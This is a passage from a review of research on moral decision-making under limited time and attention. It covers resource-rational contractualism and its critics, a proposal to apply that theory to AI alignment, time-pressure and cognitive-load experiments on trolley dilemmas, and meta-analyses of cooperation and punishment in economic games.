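All these models assume that people have some idea of how well a rule works and how much they would gain by thinking further. *Moral decision-making with bounded cognitive resources and limited information* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) covers people who lack facts as well as thinking capacity. The same three researchers have also run experiments on how people learn from outcomes. Participants faced a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice they saw what happened, and they came to rely more on whichever way of deciding had led to better results.

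People who learn this way don't have to calculate the value of thinking each time. But what they learn depends on the feedback they see, and the traffic judges in Leiser and Schatzberg's study saw very little. Even with prompt feedback, people can learn the wrong lesson from a few cases. Suppose that breaking a certain safety rule has a one in ten chance of causing a serious injury and otherwise saves time. Someone who breaks it five times has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no injury, and may conclude that the rule is pointless.

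### What the critics dispute

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism. In their response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues welcome the commentaries for clarifying the theory's limits and use them to revise it. In the original article, they had anticipated some of the objections.

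Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that agreement may not be the only goal that can unify rules, welfare sums and bargaining. One alternative is global consequentialism, which judges rules and habits as well as acts by their results. Another is to allow for doubt about which moral theory is true by weighting each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is right. Agents with limited time and computation who pursued either goal would also need shortcuts and have reason to think harder when the stakes were high.

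The evidence so far supports this objection. Agrawal and Danks derive the same prediction about stakes from consequentialism. In Wu and colleagues' triage case, treating the sickest patient first could be either what the patients would agree to or what does the most good. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews other accounts, including Gigerenzer's view that moral heuristics help groups hold together.

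The original article offers some evidence for agreement specifically. People generally think that a promise binds them until the other person releases them, even if breaking it would do slightly more good. They also give more weight to their friends' welfare than to strangers', which fits a theory based on relationships better than one that counts everyone equally. But a consequentialist can answer that a firm rule about promises does the most good in the long run. To tell the two theories apart, researchers need cases like the ten tokens, where agreement favours an equal division but giving everything to one person produces the greatest total. Participants also need enough time to work out either answer, since people in a hurry might default to sharing equally whatever their goal.

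Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that Levine and colleagues understate how many moral judgments their theory cannot easily explain, such as judgments about animals and people not yet born. Neither group can offer anything in a negotiation or walk away from one. Including them in an imagined negotiation would require deciding how much bargaining power to give a cow, for example, and the theory provides no way to do that. Many of us also think that living people with no bargaining power still have basic rights, a judgment that Levine and colleagues had already conceded is outside the theory's present scope. Lloyd adds that they overstate how much rival consequentialist and deontological theories fail to explain.

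Kardos (2026), in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that computing capacity alone determines which method people use. He points to people's preferences for certain kinds of judgment and to the persistence of habits. A doctor with a free hour might still take patients in order because she is used to it. Levine and colleagues also mention the influence of unusual cases, stakes and self-interest, but they expect all of these to act by changing whether thinking is worth the time and effort. A habit that persists even when thinking is easy and useful does not fit that account.

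The footbridge case fits poorly with the prediction about stakes. Five lives depend on the decision, yet most people keep to the rule against pushing the man. They may have thought hard and still decided that the rule was right. If so, following a rule is weak evidence of low effort. Reputation may also matter, because people tend to trust someone who refuses to sacrifice others. Where safety depends on everyone doing what the others expect, as in air traffic control, higher stakes are a reason to follow the rules more strictly.

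The theory also lacks a formal account of what a contract is and how the mind stores one. Without that account, researchers can't count the steps needed to draw up, compare or revise a contract, so they can only informally rank methods by how much computation they require. Some programmers have written contracts as software that carries out an agreement automatically. These contracts are exact, but they have led to large losses in situations nobody foresaw. One suggestion in the commentaries is that the mind represents contracts as programs that handle probabilities. Such a contract might permit someone to act for another person if they were confident enough that the person would want them to.

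### A proposal for AI systems

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommend building AI systems that choose among the same methods. A system would apply a stored rule in routine cases, simulate a negotiation when the stakes were higher, and bring in real people for new situations that affect many of them. In an experiment reported in the paper, a simple prompt encouraged a language model to balance effort against accuracy when choosing between following rules and simulating a bargain.

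To choose a method, the system would maximise the expected value of

(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method).

Suppose two people are affected, and an option's score is the product of their gains minus a penalty for the computation it uses. Following a rule gives each person a gain of 2 with a penalty of 1, so it scores 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Simulating a negotiation gives each a gain of 2.5 with a penalty of 5, so it scores 2.5 × 2.5 − 5 = 1.25, and the system should follow the rule. If the gains double and the penalties stay the same, the scores become 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 and 5 × 5 − 5 = 20, and the system should simulate the negotiation.

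The formula has a flaw: its choice of method depends on the units used to record each person's gains. If the second person's gains in the example with smaller gains are recorded in units half the size, 2 becomes 4 and 2.5 becomes 5. The scores are then 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 for the rule and 2.5 × 5 − 5 = 7.5 for the negotiation, so the system switches from the rule to the negotiation although nothing about the two people has changed. Nash's solution avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract an amount for computation. Doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every arrangement, so the best one stays the best. Using the logarithm of the product would fix the formula, since a change of units would then add the same amount to every score. The designers would still have to decide how many seconds of computing are worth a given gain to a person. They would also have to exclude arrangements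 that leave people worse off, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues accept that other researchers may prefer a different ideal, such as the greatest total welfare or principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The choice matters because negotiated agreements reflect the parties' bargaining power. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 100 units together. Without a deal, the employer would have 60 and the worker nothing. Nash's solution splits the extra 40 equally, so the employer gets 80 and the worker 20. Many people would call this exploitation, and more computation would not change the split, because 80 to 20 is the exact solution.

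A less exact method might produce a division that more people would accept. Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest that people may agree to share more equally when they choose a general rule for a whole society without knowing whether they will be in the stronger or the weaker position. In their theory, such a rule approximates the ideal of negotiating each case but takes less effort. People who think the worker deserves more than 20 will prefer the rule to case-by-case negotiation.

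## Experiments that hurry people through moral dilemmas

Wu and colleagues raised the stakes of a decision and let participants think for as long as they liked. Many other experimenters instead give everyone the same dilemma and limit how long some participants can think about it, or how much attention they can give it. Most of these experiments test Joshua Greene's dual-process model.

On this model, the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge triggers an automatic emotional response against it. Greene attributes characteristically deontological judgments to such responses and characteristically consequentialist ones to controlled thinking. Comparing five deaths with one is easy, but acting on the comparison requires overcoming the feeling, which takes time and attention. Pulling a lever provokes a weaker feeling, which would explain why more people approve of it. If the model is right,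 people with less time or attention should make fewer consequentialist choices, especially in cases like the footbridge.

To reduce thinking, experimenters usually set a deadline or add a memory task. In a typical memory task, participants see a pattern of five dots in a grid, keep it in mind while they judge the dilemma, and then pick it out from four patterns. To increase thinking, experimenters make people wait before answering or ask them to reflect carefully. All these methods can go wrong. A deadline may stop people from finishing reading the dilemma, participants can ignore the dots, and someone asked to reflect may guess which answer the experimenter expects.

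### The main experiments

In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) showed 82 people footbridge-type dilemmas on a screen, letter by letter. In one condition, digits ran beneath the text, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This task slowed consequentialist judgments by about three quarters of a second but did not slow deontological ones. Greene and colleagues took the delay as direct evidence that consequentialist judgment depends on controlled thinking. The task did not change how often people gave each answer, though. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) call these results partial support, because Greene and colleagues had predicted that consequentialist judgments would become slower, rarer or both.

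*Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) did find that hurrying people changed the answers themselves. In one experiment, 67 people had either a short or a long fixed time to answer. In another, 80 people were asked either to answer quickly or to deliberate thoroughly. Hurried participants gave more deontological answers, but only in dilemmas where saving more people requires using physical force on an innocent person as a means to that end. The model predicts this pattern, though both experiments were small.

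Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Of these, 1,102 judged four dilemmas, either within 35 seconds or after a compulsory 35-second wait. The dilemmas were the switch case, the footbridge case, a hospital watchman who can divert poisonous fumes from three patients to one, and an overloaded lifeboat that will sink unless someone throws out an injured passenger who will die anyway. The table gives the percentage who made the consequentialist choice.

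| Dilemma | Deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66 | 59 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 |
| Fumes | 59 | 55 |
| Lifeboat | 46 | 51 |
| Average | 48.6 | 45.3 |

The difference in the averages could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the switch and footbridge cases are statistically significant, and both go against the dual-process model.

More frequent guessing by hurried participants cannot alone explain the results in both the footbridge and switch cases. Random answers pull every percentage towards 50. If 29 per cent of hurried participants had guessed in the footbridge case, the consequentialist share would have risen from 15 to 25 per cent, which matches the observed rise. But the same amount of guessing in the switch case would have lowered the share from 59 to about 56 per cent, whereas the observed share rose to 66 per cent.

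Tinghög and colleagues also tested 311 Swedish students with tasks that strained their attention, such as remembering seven-digit numbers. These students made the consequentialist choice 46.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for students with easier tasks. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it too could be due to chance. Neither time pressure nor the attention tasks changed how often participants gave money to charity instead of keeping it.

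Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) found that hurried participants were more consequentialist, the opposite of the predicted effect. They ran four online experiments using only footbridge-type dilemmas, with 344 to 709 participants each. They told one group to think fast and gave it a deadline, and told the other to consider the scenario carefully and made it wait.

Comparing separate groups doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, so Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked each participant for the first answer that came to mind, under time pressure, and then for another after thinking it over. If the dual-process model is right, people who end with the consequentialist answer should usually have started with the deontological one and corrected it.

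According to Quinlan and Cohen, participants gave the consequentialist answer both in a hurry and after further thought in about 74 per cent of cases, and the deontological answer both times in 10 per cent. They switched to the consequentialist answer in 11 per cent and away from it in about 5 per cent. Further thought therefore raised the consequentialist share only from about 79 to 85 per cent. In seven out of eight cases where the final answer was consequentialist, the hurried answer had been too.

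People who give the deontological answer also seem to notice the lives at stake without much effort. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, compared ordinary dilemmas with reversed ones, in which pulling the lever would kill five people to save one, so that deontological and utilitarian views both favor refusing. People who refused in the ordinary version were less confident than people who refused in the reversed one, which suggests that the five deaths troubled them. Having to remember a complex dot pattern did not reduce this difference in confidence, as it should have if people needed controlled thinking to take the consequences into account.

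### What 68 studies add up to

A meta-analysis by the philosopher Paul Rehren (2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. It included studies of deadlines, delays, memory tasks and instructions to reflect, as well as some in which participants were short of sleep, stressed or tired from an earlier task.

The studies measured answers on different scales, so he converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A positive g here means that people who could think more gave more consequentialist answers. The pooled result was g = 0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.12. If 50 of every 100 hurried people make the consequentialist choice, a g of 0.06 means that about 53 of every 100 unhurried people do, and the top of the interval means that about 55 do.

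An effect of this size is far too small for a typical study to detect, since the studies averaged about 200 participants. With two groups of 100, an experimenter has a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 69 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 53 per cent, she would need more than 4,300 people in each group. If the true effect is that small, a study with 200 people will usually miss it, and any significant result will greatly overestimate its size.

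Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published studies may exaggerate the effect. Rehren found strong signs of this. Almost no small published studies had results that went against the dual-process model, though chance alone should have produced some. He used two methods to correct for the missing studies. One estimates how many are missing and what their results would have been. It added 17 results and lowered the pooled g to −0.02. The other uses the trend from small studies to large ones to estimate the result of a perfectly precise study. It gave −0.11, which would mean thinking makes people slightly less consequentialist, but this method tends to overcorrect.

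Houston's master's thesis at Harvard, *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere* (2010), never reached a journal. Its four online experiments, with 686 participants in total, failed to interfere with consequentialist judgment. Rehren included this and other unpublished work, but he could not include studies that nobody wrote up.

An average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions. The results vary much more than chance would explain, with a standard measure of their disagreement at 433 when chance alone would give about 108. Rehren therefore looked for kinds of study in which the predicted effect appears. The dual-process model predicts the largest effect in footbridge-type dilemmas, but studies that used only these had a pooled g of 0.03. The effect was clearer among Europeans and among students (g = 0.15 for each), but Rehren knew of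 no version of the model that predicts either result. He made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The number of lives at stake may also matter. Quinlan and Cohen describe experiments in which Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) asked people about killing one person to save either five or 500. When the killing would save five, participants doing a demanding memory task approved of it less often than those doing an easy one. When it would save 500, the difficulty of the task made no difference. This fits the model if people can recognize such a large benefit without much thought. But critics of that reading point out that the number of lives mattered only to people who were hurried or distracted, which would mean that people became more sensitive to consequences when they had less capacity to think.

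### Did the participants think less?

A defender of the dual-process model can reply that many of these experiments hardly limited anyone's thinking, since a deadline of 35 seconds leaves time to read a short dilemma and think about it. Tinghög and colleagues did test whether time pressure makes people rely on intuition, but in a separate session with a deadline of 7 seconds. They asked people to choose between a bowl of 100 jellybeans with 9 per cent winners and a bowl of 10 with 10 per cent winners. Under time pressure, 34 per cent chose the larger bowl, which had the worse odds, compared with 18 per cent after a delay. This result does not show that a 35-second deadline would have the same effect.

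Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, used a stricter limit. They gave 25 students 8 seconds to read a proposed action and accept or reject it, and gave another 28 unlimited time. The hurried students took little more than half as long as the others, yet both groups accepted 22 per cent of the actions in footbridge-like cases. In switch-like cases, the hurried students accepted 71 per cent and the others 68 per cent. But all the students had read about the danger at their own pace before the proposed action appeared, so some may have begun weighing the options before the clock started.

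Rehren's data give the objection some support. Many researchers checked whether their manipulation had worked, and the studies with successful checks had a pooled g of 0.11, significantly above zero. But this did not differ significantly from the result for the other studies. The most common check was whether hurried people answered faster, which they can do without reasoning less, for example by reading faster.

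Other results in the meta-analysis count against the objection. Using several methods at once should limit thinking more than using one. But studies that combined methods, including those by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, had a pooled g of −0.09, which is in the opposite direction from what the dual-process model predicts. Rehren adds that if the manipulations usually fail, these experiments do not test the model, so its defenders cannot cite the favourable ones as evidence either.

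Very short deadlines can apparently change some moral choices. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, gave 150 people at a Chinese university 30 everyday dilemmas in which they could help someone in danger or carry on with an important task of their own. After reading each story, participants had unlimited time, 3 seconds or 1.9 seconds to choose. Both deadlines made them choose to help more often. But these dilemmas set other people's interests against the participant's own, and helping may be both what a moral rule requires and what does the most good, so the result does not show whether haste makes people more likely to follow rules or to weigh consequences. Participants also pressed the same key every time they chose to help, so haste may have made them more likely to press that key.

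Greene has since revised his view. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that there is a compelling case that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that these dilemmas engage separate emotional and rational processes, and cites studies of people with brain damage as the best evidence. In one such study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, were more willing than other people to approve of acts like pushing the man. Quinlan and Cohen, who describe the study, doubt that this kind of evidence supports the model. Even if the two processes exist, the theory no longer predicts which answer a deadline will favour unless one process is slower or takes more effort.

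### Separating outcomes, rules and inaction

Someone who refuses to push the man may care a lot about the rule against killing or little about how many people survive. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma cannot distinguish the two. In 2013 Conway and Gawronski addressed this with process dissociation, which adds cases where the harmful act would do more harm than it prevents, such as killing five people to save one. In those cases, both the rule and the outcomes count against acting.

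The method assumes that outcomes settle a share U of people's answers, that the rule settles a share D of the rest, and that people otherwise accept the act. It follows that

U = (refusals in the added cases) − (refusals in the ordinary cases)

D = (refusals in the ordinary cases) ÷ (1 − U).

Suppose people refuse in 50 per cent of ordinary cases and 80 per cent of added cases. Then U is 0.30 and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71. Suppose a memory task then raises refusals in the ordinary cases to 60 per cent. If refusals in the added cases fall to 76 per cent, U drops to 0.16 and D stays at 0.71, so people have become less sensitive to outcomes. If refusals in the added cases rise to 90 per cent instead, U stays at 0.30 and D rises to 0.86, so people are relying more on the rule. An experimenter who used only the ordinary cases would see the same rise from 50 to 60 per cent either way.

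The dual-process model predicts that people with less time or attention will have a lower U. Conway and Gawronski found this when they had 56 students judge dilemmas while memorising strings of characters. Rehren pooled 12 studies that used the method, with 2,577 participants. The result for U was g = 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, which is in the direction the model predicts but not conclusive.

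A hurried person may also prefer to do nothing, whatever the dilemma. In most sacrificial dilemmas, doing nothing counts as the deontological choice, so this preference looks like respect for a rule. Gawronski and colleagues therefore developed the CNI model, named after its measures of sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and preference for inaction (I). It adds dilemmas in which a moral rule requires people to act, such as by stopping someone else from killing. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) explains how the model works.

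The outcomes settle the answer with probability C. If they do not, the rule settles it with probability N. If neither does, the person favours doing nothing with probability I. The probability that neither settles the answer and the person favours acting is therefore r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). In one experiment, Ng and colleagues asked 83 people to follow their gut reactions and estimated C at 0.20, N at 0.40 and I at 0.48, which makes r about 0.25. The table compares what these numbers imply with how often participants approved of acting. It uses trolley-like examples in place of the study's stories.

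| Act | Probability of approval | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save five | C + r | 45% | 44% |
| Kill five to save one | r | 25% | 26% |
| Stop someone from killing five to save one | C + (1 − C)N + r | 77% | 78% |
| Stop someone from killing one to save five | (1 − C)N + r | 57% | 56% |

Studies that use this model have not settled how haste affects moral choices. In two experiments with 194 people each, Gawronski and colleagues found that a memory task strengthened the preference for inaction and left the other two measures unchanged. With this pattern, people make fewer consequentialist choices without caring less about outcomes. But Ng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which time pressure lowered sensitivity to consequences without affecting the preference for inaction.

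A more recent experiment suggests that cognitive load makes people more willing to act. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, used easy and hard dot patterns to vary the load on about 100 Chinese students. When saving five people required the participant to kill one, students with a hard pattern made the consequentialist choice 71 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for those with an easy one. In the other version, a friend was about to kill the one person, and the participant could save the five by not interfering. The shares were then 70 per cent with a hard pattern and 75 per cent with an easy one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the hard pattern had mainly made students prefer inaction, it should have lowered the share in the first version and raised it in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with attention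 to spare think more about their own responsibility for causing harm, and so become less willing to act.

Random answers also distort the results of both methods. Quinlan and Cohen object that both methods treat every answer that does not fit a principle as a sign that the person was not applying it, when the person may have tried to apply it and made a mistake. If the participants in the table had answered one question in five at random, the CNI model's estimate of C would be 0.16 instead of 0.20, and its estimate of N would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. If haste caused those random answers, it would seem to make people care less about both outcomes and rules, when it had only made them answer some questions at random.

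The choice of analysis can even create a result. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, re-examined data from 197 students that seemed to link long-term stress with a preference for inaction. The link appeared when they reduced each six-point rating to a yes or a no, but not when they used the full ratings. They also found no link in a new sample of 208 people.

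### Thinking about reasons

Ng and colleagues varied what people thought about, rather than using deadlines or memory tasks to limit how much they thought. They asked some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and others to follow their gut reactions. In three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms. Their average sensitivity to norms (N) was 0.49 in the first experiment, compared with 0.40 for those who followed their gut reactions. It was 0.62 compared with 0.56 in the second, and 0.67 compared with 0.61 in the third. Their sensitivity to consequences was higher in only one of the three.

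The extra sensitivity to norms did not seem to come from longer thought. The groups took about the same time once Ng and colleagues had excluded unusually slow participants. In the third experiment, they asked another group to take a moment to think about their gut reactions. This group took as long as the one that thought about reasons, but its sensitivity to norms (N) was only 0.59.

These results fit poorly with a theory that links reflection with consequentialist judgment. They are easy to miss because thinking about reasons did not significantly change how often participants accepted harm in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. However, the participants asked for reasons also expected to explain some of their answers later, while the others knew they would not have to. The first group may therefore have chosen answers that were easier to defend to a stranger, such as that killing is wrong.

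Other researchers have tested how a task that demands attention affects moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a moral judgment but cannot give a reason for it. Many of Haidt's participants did this when he asked about the brother and sister. In two of four early studies by McHugh and colleagues, a demanding task made people less likely to give reasons. A larger, pre-registered study with 1,686 participants, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), found that such a task made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded. The task did not change their verdicts, so a study that recorded only verdicts would have missed its effect.

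## Experiments that hurry people when money is at stake

Most of these experiments asked people to judge imaginary acts, and nobody gained or lost anything by the answer. Someone who says they would sacrifice a great deal for strangers in a story might not give a real stranger a dollar. Economists and psychologists therefore also study games played for real money, in which players can earn more at other players' expense.

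### Four players and a common project

In the public goods game, four strangers get $4 each and privately decide how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all four, including anyone who paid in nothing. A player who contributes c dollars, when the four together contribute T dollars, ends up with

4 − c + 2T/4 dollars.

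If everyone contributes everything, T is 16 and each player leaves with $8. If nobody contributes, each keeps $4. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, those three get $6 each and the fourth gets $10. Every dollar contributed is worth $2 to the group but returns only 50 cents to the giver. A player who cares only about her own money will therefore keep all of her $4, whatever she expects the others to do.

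The players meet once and stay anonymous, so nobody can build a reputation or return a favour. The game can show whether people in a hurry are more or less selfish, but it cannot distinguish consequentialists from deontologists, because contributing produces the greatest total, follows the rule of doing one's share, and is what the four players would agree to if they could talk.

Higher contributions under time pressure are evidence of intuitive cooperation only if players understand the game, since someone who thinks that contributing pays may contribute out of greed. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, report that 46 per cent of participants in one early experiment failed to identify the contribution that would earn the most for themselves, the one that would earn the most for the group, or both.

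### Do people give more in a hurry?

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012). Across ten studies, people who decided faster tended to contribute more. Generous people may be quick, or they may have found the choice easy, an explanation developed in models of response times. In two of the studies, Rand, Greene and Nowak therefore controlled the timing, telling some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. In the laboratory version, hurried students who met the deadline contributed 15 percentage points more of their money than students who waited as told, or about 61 cents of the $4 they had to divide.

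David Rand and his colleagues explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people deciding quickly do what usually benefits them in daily life, while reflection adjusts the choice to what benefits them in the case at hand. A doctor who stays late to help a colleague will usually get help in return, so over the years helping becomes a habit. If she has to decide quickly whether to help someone she will never meet again, she follows the habit. If she has time, she may notice that this person can never return the favor, and go home. As in Greene's account of trolley cases, a learned response competes with a calculation, but here the calculation is about the player's own earnings.

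The hypothesis makes predictions that a general theory of kind instincts does not. Haste should not make people more generous if daily life has taught them that cooperation does not benefit them, or if they have played many such games and learned not to rely on the habit there. Haste should also make little difference where cooperating is profitable, because habit and reflection then lead to the same choice. Rand's meta-analysis *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), which pooled 67 studies of haste, distraction and similar methods, supported this last prediction. Relying on intuition went with 17.3 per cent more cooperation (about 6 percentage points) where cooperating cost the player money, but with no significant difference where it could earn the player money.

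### Twenty-one laboratories

*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the laboratory experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand advised on the design, and every laboratory registered its plans in advance. Hurried participants contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, or about a cent and a half out of $4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more, and results differed between laboratories no more than chance would produce. Leaving out people who had misunderstood the game, or who had played similar ones before, did not produce the predicted effect either.

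However, 66 per cent of the hurried participants had missed the deadline. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded them, along with the few in the other group who had answered too soon, hurried people appeared to contribute 10.4 points more. Similarly, the difference in the original experiment shrinks from 15 points to 8.6 when everyone is included. The interval for the smaller difference runs from −1.8 to 19.0, so it could be due to chance.

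Excluding people who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to change how much people give when it doesn't. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give $3, the other half decide slowly and give $1, and a deadline changes nobody's contribution. The average is $2 with or without the deadline. But the slow half miss it, and once the experimenter drops them, the hurried group's average is $3. In the group told to wait, nearly everyone does, so almost nobody is dropped, the average stays at $2, and hurrying appears to have raised contributions by $1.

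Excluding people who miss the deadline can also hide a real effect. Suppose half of the participants decide quickly and normally give $1, the other half decide slowly and normally give $3, and a deadline makes everyone give $1 more. The true average rises from $2 to $3. But if the experimenter drops the slow half, the remaining people give $2, the same as the average without a deadline.

Keeping everyone in the analysis avoids both errors, because people were assigned to the groups at random. But it can understate the effect of haste on those who do hurry. In the replication, 34 per cent of the hurried group decided within ten seconds, compared with 7.5 per cent of the group told to wait. The instructions therefore made about 27 per cent of people decide within ten seconds when they would otherwise have taken longer. If the instructions changed only those people's contributions, the top of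 the interval, 1.9 points for the whole group, would correspond to about 7 points for them. So the replication does not rule out a moderate effect on people who decide within ten seconds.

That calculation favors the hypothesis, because most latecomers were also hurrying. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the group with a deadline averaged between 11 and 16 seconds, and the other group between 22 and 34. Bouwmeester and colleagues add that the deadline could have caused the 10-point difference only if it had also made the latecomers less generous, by enough to cancel the difference out. They think it more likely that people who decided quickly were already more generous.

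Isler and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by getting people to meet the deadline. They let 935 British participants practise with the on-screen slider and told them that anyone who missed the time limit would earn nothing more from the game. Few people were late. Among those who read the original instructions, hurried people contributed 7.4 points more with no one excluded, though the interval (−0.2 to 15.1) just includes zero. This is the best single piece of evidence for the hypothesis from researchers outside Rand's group, but the estimate is much less precise than the replication's.

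Ten seconds may also be too long to prevent reasoning, especially when participants can first read the instructions without a time limit. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), Capraro and Cococcioni put the instructions and the choice on the same screen and set a time limit for both. In a prisoner's dilemma with 837 people, this extreme pressure lowered cooperation by about 11 points. But people this rushed may not understand how cooperating helps the other player, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that their first impulse was selfish. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a review of this research, lists one other experiment, by Goeschl and Lohse, in which hurried people cooperated less.

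### Two meta-analyses of nearly the same experiments

In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,087 participants, including people who answered after the time limit. Conditions meant to promote intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points. In six of the experiments, with 7 per cent of the participants, people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason, and the average effect was about 15 points. Without these six, the pooled effect fell to 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

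In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, Rand (2019) replied with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments that also included latecomers. He found an effect of 3.1 points, which fell to 1.6 points without the emotion experiments but remained statistically significant (p = 0.009). Rand concludes that the evidence supports the hypothesis, for which Kvarven and colleagues see no robust evidence.

The two analyses differ partly in which games they included. Rand included games in which one player moves after seeing what the other has done, while Kvarven and colleagues left these out of their main analysis. Rand thinks this explains why they found no effect, but they report that adding such games did not change their result. The two estimates are close. On a stake of $4, one is 4 cents and the other about 6, though only one meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. A single experiment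 would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one percentage point of the stake.

The larger disagreement is over the emotion experiments. Rand counts them as evidence about intuition, but Kvarven and colleagues suspect that participants told to follow their hearts take it as a request to be nice. That seems plausible, and these experiments provide little evidence about haste anyway, since people can consult their feelings for as long as they like. In the experiments that used time pressure, Kvarven and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.6 points, not distinguishable from zero.

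Rand also argues that experiments in which more people met the deadline would show larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues checked this across the existing experiments and found no clear relationship.

Results are similar for simple gifts, where one person decides how much to hand over and nobody doubles the money. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and found an overall effect very close to zero, in line with what Tinghög and colleagues found for gifts to charity.

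### Punishing people who let others down

Cooperation tends to collapse when some players take advantage of the rest, and players can prevent this by paying to punish those who do. Punishing a stranger brings the punisher no money, so punishment can also be a costly service to others. Many researchers have studied punishment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Some found that people with less time or attention reject unfair offers more often, some found that they reject them less often, and some found no difference.

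*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) used a prisoner's dilemma instead, to measure cooperation and punishment separately. If both players cooperated, each gained 10 cents. If only one did, that player lost 10 cents and the defector gained 20. If neither did, neither gained or lost anything. Participants could then spend up to 5 cents on punishment, and each cent spent took 10 cents from the partner. They played 20 rounds, each with a different partner. The partners were in fact computer programs, and half of them cooperated.

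A hurried person may punish a defector for defecting, or may be punishing everyone. To separate the two, Philippsen and colleagues assumed that a participant who has cooperated with a defector punishes the defection with probability M and otherwise punishes for no particular reason with probability b. The chance of punishment is then

M + (1 − M)b.

Cooperators have no reason to punish other cooperators, so the rate at which they do gives b. For example, if M is 0.50 and b is 0.10, participants punish 55 per cent of defectors. If haste lowers M to 0.40 and raises b to 0.25, they still punish 55 per cent, so counting punished defectors alone would not reveal either change.

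In the first experiment, 206 people had either unlimited time or five seconds for each decision, and very few missed the limit. Time pressure lowered M, raised b, and made people who had defected more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. These effects were small, and time pressure did not significantly change how often participants cooperated.

Random button-pressing by hurried participants can explain only part of these results. If one choice in five were random in the example above, M would seem to fall from 0.50 to 0.44 and b to rise from 0.10 to 0.18, which is the pattern that Philippsen and colleagues found. But random choices would also have lowered the estimate for defectors who punish cooperators, and that estimate rose.

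The second experiment tested the effect of delay by making half of its 508 participants wait 30 seconds and consider whether and how to punish. This raised M and left b unchanged, so the extra time did more than reduce careless choices. It also made defectors more likely to punish other defectors, which is harder to call a moral improvement. And people who look at a list of punishments for half a minute may come to think they are expected to punish.

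In the third experiment, all 527 participants waited, but some had to think about whether punishing would be profitable and others about whether the partner had been fair. Those who thought about profit punished defectors less. This result, like those of the experiments in which Ng and colleagues asked people for reasons, suggests that the effect of deliberation depends on what people think about. Together, the three experiments are evidence that people need some time to direct punishment at wrongdoers. They do not show that the punishment was right, and Philippsen and colleagues accept that some of it may have been revenge.

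### Strangers and small sums

When players have $4 to divide, the most generous choice costs them only $2, so they have little reason to think hard even without a deadline. In the first punishment experiment, participants with unlimited time typically took 3.5 seconds to decide whether to punish, and hurried participants took 2.4, so the time limit removed about one second of thought. If $2,000 depended on the choice, people with unlimited time would probably think for much longer, and a deadline might then change their choices a good deal, in either direction.

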